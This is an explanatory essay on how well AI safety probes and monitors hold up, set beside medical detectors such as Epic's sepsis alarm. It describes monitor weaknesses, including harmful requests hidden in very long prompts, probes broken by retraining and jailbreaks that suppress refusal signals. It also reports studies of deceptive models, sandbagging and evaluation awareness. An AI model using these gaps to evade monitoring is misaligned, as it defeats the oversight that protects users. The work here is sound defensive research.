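A probe is fitted to one version of a language model, but developers may retrain the model at any time. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to small models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed near chance. The models still held the information the probes had detected, but in a different arrangement. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions and fitted a correction, a set of multiplications and additions that turned the new activations into the old ones. This restored the probes in all nine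 cases and needed no new labels. A company that updates its model but keeps its old probe could therefore lose most of the probe's protection, even if users behave as before.

This is a reason to repeat validation more often, and London already asks for repeated checks. Monitors are also faster to retest than lithium, since a developer can run thousands of stored prompts through a new model in an afternoon, while a new drug trial takes years. The more serious difference is that people can react to a monitor. Antibiotics are a better comparison here, because they also passed their trials before bacteria evolved resistance to them.

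What matters, then, is how much a good test result says about cases unlike those in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the kinds of attack that its developers tested, and that a share q of real attacks is of other kinds, of which it catches a share s. Overall it catches

(1 − q) × 95% + q × s

If q is 20%, the total is between 76% and 96%, depending on s. More testing on the familiar kinds would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't help estimate s. The value of s can determine whether to rely on the monitor. In the earlier example, where use increased fivefold and the break-even point was 80%, the monitor would have to catch at least a fifth of the unfamiliar kinds, even if every flag stopped an attack.

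Knowing why a detector works can help predict where it will fail. Anyone who knew that Wang and colleagues' probes relied on typical phrasing and alarming words could have predicted that they would raise false alarms on innocent questions, before collecting any examples. Testing could also have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to try such questions.

### A double standard about certainty

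It is unclear whether anyone can get good enough explanations. Neel Nanda, a co-author of Google's probe study, has spent much of his career on interpretability, the attempt to understand what neural networks compute, and he doubts it will ever provide certainty.

Nanda thinks there is a double standard in an argument he used to accept, that researchers must look inside a model to be sure it is safe. According to this argument, good behaviour proves little because a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, but it would have much more trouble faking its internal computation. In his view, people who argue this way dismiss behavioural tests for falling short of certainty without asking whether interpretability would do better.

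Nanda thinks understanding a model's workings would not reliably reveal deception either. Networks pack more concepts into each layer than the layer has numbers, so the concepts overlap, and the tools that separate them make errors. Showing that a model is not deceptive is even harder, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule that out. Nanda takes "highly reliable" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioral testing to reach that level for AI far more capable than people, unless AI researchers themselves find something new. He recommends combining many imperfect checks, such as having another model read the AI's written reasoning, questioning several copies separately to look for inconsistencies, and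 offering it fake opportunities to misbehave. Interpretability belongs among these checks because its mistakes are likely to differ from theirs.

If a detector misses a share p of bad cases, it will catch n random ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, a tester therefore needs to see 299 catches without a miss, and to be as confident that p is below 0.1%, 2,995. Developers can generate that many artificial attacks, but the calculation then applies only to attacks generated in the same way. There is no such collection of a model's own attempts to cause a catastrophe.

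Nanda's readers raised several objections, including that behavioural tests cannot, even in principle, distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers throughout the tests. The difference would not matter if the two models behaved identically on every possible input, so the objection concerns untested inputs, for which evidence from inside the model might be indispensable. Another reader pointed out that companies work hard to make a model's answers look friendly. If they put less pressure on its internals, those may remain better evidence than the answers. Nanda agreed in principle, but he thinks some behavioural tests could withstand the pressure.

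The most ambitious suggestion was for researchers to understand 99.9% of a model and then run only the part they understand. A sceptic answered that existing explanations address small pieces of a model and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those pieces. When someone else mentioned a deception probe that was 95% to 99% accurate, Nanda said he would be shocked if probes ever gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

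An uninterpreted probe takes its input from inside the model, but developers trust it because it sorted labelled cases correctly, which is the same reason they would trust a behavioural test. If Nanda is right, it would be unfair to reject a probe merely because nobody can fully explain it, since nobody can fully explain the alternatives either. It would be just as wrong to trust a probe more than its test results warrant because its input comes from inside the model.

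### What a partial explanation can buy

A rough explanation may still help a developer who can't get a complete one. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie, then tested the probe on other situations. In one, the model acts as a trader and has to report whether it used inside information. In another, called sandbagging, it has instructions to do badly on some tasks on purpose. A separate difficulty is that examples like these may not capture deception at all.

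The ordinary probe transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on the new situations reached about 0.87 or more, so the activations did contain the needed information. Training on the role-play examples had led the ordinary probe to rely on the wrong features of the activations.

Yoo and Skapars then broke the activations down into 100 principal components, which are patterns in which many activations rise and fall together, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6. The researchers kept the 19 components that got a 6 in two separate rounds and trained a new probe on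 those alone, still using only the role-play examples.

On the trading reports the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. A search that could use labelled examples from the new situation to pick components reached 0.929, so the descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the starting score and what was possible. On sandbagging they closed only 25%, raising the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662 when 0.832 was possible. A third test was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well on it. Picking the 19 components with the most variation worked much less well on both of the harder tests, so the gain did not come just from using fewer components.

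The descriptions partly explain this. One component that helped in both situations contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, a contrast that could plausibly indicate deception almost anywhere. But the search also picked, for both situations, a component that the language model had rated only 3 and that seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of project updates. Either the description missed something or the component helped for a reason nobody would have guessed.

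The method is attractive because it needs no examples from the new situation, unlike the remedy that worked in Jayabahu's game. But an AUROC of 0.881 is far below what a company would need to screen millions of exchanges, and these results come from one small model and one set of training examples. Interpretation gave Yoo and Skapars a better detector, but they could tell that the descriptions had helped only because they had labelled trading reports and sandbagging cases to test it on.

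### Signals that can be read but do not drive behaviour

The signal a probe reads may predict what a model does without affecting it, just as a barometer's falling needle predicts a storm without causing it. Researchers can test for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activations while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) did this for hallucinations, false statements made up by language models. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. To get a direction, they subtracted the average activations on correctly answered questions from the average on wrongly answered ones. They then added this direction to the models' activations at six strengths, some positive and some negative. In the larger models,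 probes predicted somewhat better than chance whether an answer would be wrong. This steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues suggest that the signal may accompany hallucination without helping to cause it, or that steering at one layer and one position may be too crude to work. A simpler possibility is that the model never learned the answers to the trivia questions, so no change to its activations could produce them. The signal could also represent something like uncertainty, and steering might have made the model more cautious, but the experiment counted only correct answers as successes.

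The same study gives a reason not to use a probe just because one is available. In every model with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own words predicted errors better than the probe did. The advantage in AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the reported results, although the abstract gives a maximum of 0.157. The probe's one advantage was that it could flag likely errors before the model had written anything.

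In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their best probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.829. The probe they chose for further experiments, which held up better on other data, reached 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584.

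The researchers then told the model to do badly on 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They hoped that steering it away from "this is a test" would undo the sandbagging, but this recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Adding a short note about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, bringing accuracy back to about 51%.

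Despite this result, the probe may be a good detector of evaluation awareness that the researchers tested on behaviour with another cause. The model did badly because its instructions told it to, and it could follow them whether or not it recognised a test. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it didn't use its representation of being tested for this task.

Steering can also fail because it is too weak. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that evaluation awareness was easy to read in several model families, but that only strong interventions spread over many layers changed behaviour. The best layer for reading it also varied. It was typically a little before the middle of the network across the 35 models in that study, but less than a third of the way through in Nguyen's model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found it between the middle and the end in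 five models. In a sixth, a probe on the last token of the prompt was near chance at most layers, so the researchers also tried averaging over the whole prompt. These results don't contradict one another, because the studies used different models and prompts, but a developer could not safely copy a setting from one model to the next.

A probe can be a good alarm even if the internal signal it reads doesn't cause the harmful behaviour. But if the model can't carry out the behaviour without that signal, the probe should keep working in situations that nobody has tested. If the signal is only a by-product, the behaviour may well occur without it, and the probe will miss it.

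Steering shows whether adding a signal is enough to produce a behaviour, but a monitor's developers need to know whether the behaviour can happen without the signal. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier work that found more than 800 directions, all at right angles to one another, that each made a model write code. Each direction was enough by itself, so presumably none was essential, and a probe that monitored only one could miss code that the model wrote using another. The more relevant experiment is to remove the signal and see whether the model can still misbehave. Even if it can't, the result would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers tried.

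### Explanations in plain English

A newer approach is to have a language model describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, does this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the original activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activations are close to the originals. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

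The descriptions can suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. A probe could have tracked the same signal only if someone had already guessed what to look for.

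The method also helps find hidden aims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent had to uncover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. That is a large improvement, but the agent still failed more than five times out of six.

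The descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description might include a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens. Anyone can check claims about the text by reading it, but this doesn't work for claims about the model's internal processing, so the team looks for independent confirmation of those, as it did with the Russian replies.

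The training method helps explain the errors, because it rewards a description for containing enough information to recreate the activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can do this without being true. Similarly, a very tall man's friends may call him "Tiny", which identifies him but describes him wrongly.

Experiments support this concern. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in a publicly released system's descriptions with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher because the test was not very sensitive, but most specific claims could apparently be false without reducing the system's reward much. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to judge between pairs of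 descriptions. It picked the right description over one of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons, but over a copy with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 comparisons of the second kind, that is about one and a half standard errors above guessing.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. Chen reduced this growth by having the system model the range of activations that a description could fit, instead of a single best guess.

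These systems cannot replace probes, because they write hundreds of tokens for every token they examine. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A company could more sensibly run one on a sample of the tokens where a probe raised an alarm and look for recurring themes. If most of the descriptions mentioned chemistry exam questions, for instance, the developers would have a good idea of which harmless cases to test next.

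A probe can also check a verbaliser's claims. Dingeto gave a small language model extra training to keep certain facts about its input easy for a linear probe to read. A probe fitted afterwards ranked the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. This worked only for facts Dingeto had chosen in advance, and the verbaliser still stated fewer than half of them correctly.

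## What happened when medicine relied on detectors it could not explain?

Hospitals already use AI detectors, and researchers have tested some of them far more thoroughly than any probe. The strongest evidence for relying on them comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The best-documented failure is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the alarm before independent researchers had properly evaluated it.

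### A screening trial that counted missed cancers

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of 105,934 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers.

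The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A woman whose scan looks clear gets no further tests, so nobody knows at the time which clear results are wrong. Many of these errors emerge later, because a missed tumour often grows until somebody notices it. The count is imperfect, since some interval cancers start after the screening and some missed tumours stay hidden longer than two years. But random assignment should give both groups about the same number of these cases, so a large difference between the groups would come from how the scans were read.

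The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, and screening did not become noticeably worse at finding cancer.

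Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise without a matching fall in interval cancers. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 260 and 93 in the other group. AI-supported reading therefore found nearly 80 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found in a later round, and some might never have made anyone ill. Finding them raises sensitivity either way, but the number of interval cancers falls only if screening catches tumours that would soon have caused symptoms.

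None of these results depends on knowing why the software found a scan suspicious. The trial is good evidence for relying on an uninterpreted detector because it used real patients, compared the detector with existing practice and allowed two years for missed cases to be discovered. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test letting the software clear scans alone.

### A simple formula in hundreds of hospitals

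Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the first version of its sepsis model, which calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alarm.

The model was a penalised logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, fitted with a penalty that discourages large weights. Its inputs had names, unlike the activations a probe uses. The model was proprietary, but Epic told MedCity News that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). It was close to the readable kind of model that Rudin recommends.

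In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

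An alarm with low sensitivity could still be valuable if it caught the patients doctors overlooked. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives enough figures to check this for the 2,552 patients with sepsis. "On time" means before sepsis began or within three hours after.

| | Antibiotics on time | Antibiotics late or never | Total |
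|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alarm | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alarm | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The model flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated on time, but only 21% of those they treated late or not at all, the patients it could have helped most. It often missed the same patients the doctors missed, so it was a poor backup. Of the roughly 7,000 patients it flagged, about one in 38 had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

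The other alarms took up staff time. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient with a lung disease that caused breathlessness and a fast heartbeat. The system warned two or three times a day that the patient might have sepsis. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and pointed to a Colorado health system where the model had beaten the existing warning score. Although one hospital might be unusual, the results elsewhere were not much better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and more than 920,000 patients, and found an average AUROC of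 0.65.

The AUROC varied widely around that average, even within a single network of nine hospitals. In the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, it was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. It was 0.72 in the two where fewer than 5% had it. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Perhaps very sick patients without sepsis look much like patients with it, which would make the model's task harder in hospitals that have many of them.

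### What the alarm was reading

The way Epic labelled its training data partly explains this. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and its inputs included antibiotics.

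In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much the model depended on the doctors' own suspicions. For each of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that doctors might suspect sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis.

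| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row, where the model looks like a good detector, includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The second row shows the result of the usual test for an early warning. In 85% of the sepsis cases, though, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that came after those orders, the model did no better than chance.

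The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 suggests that much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from records of what doctors were already doing. Blood culture orders, which doctors often place when they strongly suspect sepsis, mattered most. Counting only the scores from before that order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids reduced it only to 0.61.

The Epic model's performance may also have dropped because an earlier cut-off leaves any model with less data. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, against 79 when they met the criteria. To estimate this effect, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So about 0.09 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 might have happened to any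 model, and the remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what it lost when it could no longer draw on doctors' decisions. By this estimate, doctors' suspicions explain less than half of the drop, though neither model was useful as an early warning.

An alarm may get doctors to act faster even if it adds little to what they already know. Physicians at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis alarm in the emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A doctor who half suspects sepsis may order a test and then get busy with another patient, and an alarm could then be a useful reminder. A reminder would not help a patient whom nobody had thought to test.

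The model's formula was simple enough for people to read, but that did not prevent any of this. Seeing antibiotics among the inputs would have been a reason for concern. But nobody could tell from the weights alone how much of the accuracy depended on doctors' actions, because that also depends on when doctors place their orders and what else changes in the record at the same time. To find out, Kamran and colleagues did not need a full explanation of the model, but they did need to suspect what it was responding to and then test it without that information. The ordinary accuracy figure could not have revealed the problem, because an AUROC of 0.62 could reflect weak but early warnings or somewhat better ones that come too late.

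A probe could have a similar fault. The language model itself recognises and refuses many harmful requests, and its activations may reflect a coming refusal. A probe that had learned to detect that signal would do well on a test set full of such requests but fail on a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing. Developers could check for this without interpreting the probe, by measuring its sensitivity only on harmful requests that the model answered.

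### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. It also replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. These trees are much harder to read than a list of weights. Hospitals could now retrain the model on their own patients' data.

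In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own records. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the threshold at each one that gave 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
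| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The old version was still running in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%, and the new version beat it at every site. The new version also mostly passed the test that the old one had failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

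The last two rows of the table are less favorable. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, this was nearly a third of all sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, as they do from the hospital's point of view, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%. No alarm could have given much warning of sepsis that began within an hour of arrival, but a hospital that planned its staffing around the 60% figure would be making a mistake.

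The comparison shows that a less readable model can be a better detector than a readable one. The evidence doesn't settle whether the complex model did better because it was complex or because hospitals tuned it, since Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the type of model and the tuning all at once. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without any local tuning at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions.

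Tuttle and colleagues also showed how much an AUROC can depend on which scores are counted. The 0.86 figure uses one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method ignores any earlier false alarms for patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, so they had few chances to trigger a false alarm.

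The researchers then evaluated the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, checking each time whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and precision from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. Hospitals often silence a patient's alarm for some hours after it goes off. With an eight-hour silence, the AUROC was 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

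Tuned versions have done much better on hourly or similar tests. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for warnings of sepsis within eight hours, at a nine-hospital group that had trained the model on its own records. The difference may come partly from the tuning and partly from how the scores were calculated. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour of the stay, which kept the model from scoring higher simply because most sepsis begins soon after arrival.

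In the study by Dutta and colleagues, too, the overall AUROC partly reflects easy cases. It was 0.89 for a whole visit, but 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom an alarm would be most useful, the AUROC was 0.75. A probe's AUROC can be inflated in the same way if its test set contains many obviously harmless prompts.

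Dutta and colleagues also repeated the 2024 check. Excluding scores recorded after doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate test reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. A combined measure of precision and sensitivity also rose with the lactate cut-off, so the cut-off may have changed which patients remained in the comparison. The new version seems to give real early warning in many cases, but it still uses medication records, so hospitals would be wise to keep repeating the check.

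### Why each hospital has to test for itself

The four health systems in Wong's study needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to get the same sensitivity from the same product. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alarms than its staff could handle. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, much like Anthropic's shadow deployment, and compare its scores with what happens to patients. The hospitals in Dutta's study did this before deciding whether to use the model.

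When the first version's problems became public in 2021, a journal editorial warned that more complex models might create "insurmountable barriers" to this kind of checking, as quoted in the AI Incident Database. That has not happened with the second version. To validate a detector, a hospital needs its scores and the patients' outcomes, and it can collect both without understanding the model's trees. A shortage of staff to do the work is a more ordinary obstacle. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, years after the critical studies and the release of a better one.

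A hospital needs only a modest amount of data to measure its alarm's sensitivity. If it expects the sensitivity to be about 60% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05², or 369, patients with sepsis. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, that is about 11,000 visits, which Michigan's hospital would see in under two months. If 100 in a million of an AI company's exchanges are harmful, the company would have to label about 3.7 million randomly chosen exchanges to find as many examples, although it could label fewer if it had some way to pick out exchanges that were more likely to be harmful.

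Local validation also depends on accurate records of which patients had the condition. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model against three common definitions of sepsis and found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The Sepsis-3 definition, as researchers apply it to hospital records, counts only patients for whom doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never suspected sepsis in a patient who had it, that patient is counted as not having sepsis, and a correct alarm is counted as a false one.

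A false alarm can also be counted as correct. It can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these may help the patient meet the criteria for sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was not large in their hospitals. When companies test a probe on exchanges labeled by a text monitor, the opposite error occurs every time the probe catches an attack that the text monitor missed, because the test records a false alarm.

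## How does a probe fail when its inputs change?

Developers train a probe on one set of cases and use it on another. Engineers call any difference between the two a distribution shift. It can happen because users send new kinds of input or because developers change the model whose activations the probe reads. In either case, the probe still produces a score for every input, and people can't tell from a score alone that the probe has failed.

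### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google's study of probes for cyberattack requests gives an unusually clear example of this failure. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on both short and long ones. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long attacks, the researchers filled a prompt with public code and placed a harmful request at the start, near the end or at the very end. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way around ordinary coding questions, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the length of several novels.

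The simplest probe, a linear one that averages its token scores, missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. Its false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts was 0.5%, about half its rate on short ones.

Suppose a service receives a million long prompts, 100 of them attacks. A probe that caught long attacks as well as short ones would raise about 5,086 alarms, 86 of them correct. The actual probe would raise about 5,000, one of them correct. Staff who watched the number of alarms would probably not notice that 85 were missing, because a count of that size often varies by 70 or so by chance. This is a silent failure, in which the probe misses more attacks but the number of alarms looks normal. Reviewers who read every alarm might notice that almost none were attacks, but they could just as well conclude that there were few attacks to find.

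The study's summary score hides the problem too. The probe's weighted error was only 6.18%. The score averages the miss rates for five kinds of attack, the false alarm rates for two kinds of ordinary prompt and those for two kinds of harmless security question, and then weights the three averages:

(50 × 0.775% + 2 × 9.8% + 5 × 58.8%) / 57 ≈ 6.18%

Long attacks are one of the five kinds, so missing nearly all of them adds only 1.7 points to the score. A 4% false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts would add about as much. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 8.8%, so a score of 6.18% is much less impressive than it seems.

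Kramár's team originally gave misses one-fifth of this weight. With its threshold chosen for that version of the score, the averaging probe missed every long attack and 93% of the attacks that build up over several turns. Its weighted error was 1.63%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.32%, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 1.9%. The team changed the weighting because it led to extremely high miss rates. Anyone choosing a detector by such a score also needs to see the separate error rates behind it.

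Validation would not have exposed the failure either. The researchers left long prompts out of the validation data they used to choose each threshold, so that the test would measure a real shift. A company that validated only on short prompts would have expected to miss roughly one attack in seven.

### Why averaging loses a short attack

Suppose a harmful request takes up 200 tokens, each with a score of +5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of n tokens, the average is

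(200 × 5 − (n − 200)) / n = −1 + 1,200/n

At 1,000 tokens the average score is +0.2, so a probe with a threshold of 0 raises an alarm. Beyond 1,200 tokens the average is below 0 and the probe raises no alarm. At 900,000 tokens the average is −0.9987, only 0.0013 above the −1 that a harmless prompt of any length averages in this example. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the averages of real harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than that.

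An attention probe, a more complex design, gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant. The problem then appears only in longer inputs. If each harmful token counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted average in the example is about +4.8 at 1,000 tokens but falls to −0.87 at 900,000. The attention probe in the Google study missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

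The obvious cure is to use the highest token score instead of the average. The 200 harmful tokens then produce a score of +5 however much code surrounds them. But a long prompt also has more chances to contain a harmless token that happens to score high. If one harmless token in a million does so, independently of the others, the chance that a prompt of n tokens triggers a false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

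Suppose a probe flags a prompt whenever its score spikes on any token, and each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false spike. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and about 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Keeping false alarms on the longer prompts to 1% would require no more than one false spike in about 90 million tokens, and measuring a rate that low on short prompts would take a very large number of them.

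One of the Google probes behaved much like this. It found the highest token value in each of 20 scoring units and added the results. It missed none of the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. A company would notice this failure quickly because so many of its users with long prompts would be flagged. The averaging probe's failure would be harder to notice, because it would let nearly every long attack through while raising almost no false alarms.

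### What helped with long prompts

A compromise between the two methods is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, a single false spike in the example gives an average of (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, which is below the threshold, while ten consecutive harmful tokens still give +5. A false alarm would require two spikes within the same ten tokens. If spikes were independent, that would happen in only about one in 120,000 of the long prompts. But they presumably cluster, for instance where a program handles passwords, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller.

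Kramár and colleagues selected a design that combines windows with an attention probe. The table compares it with some of the alternatives.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
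| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
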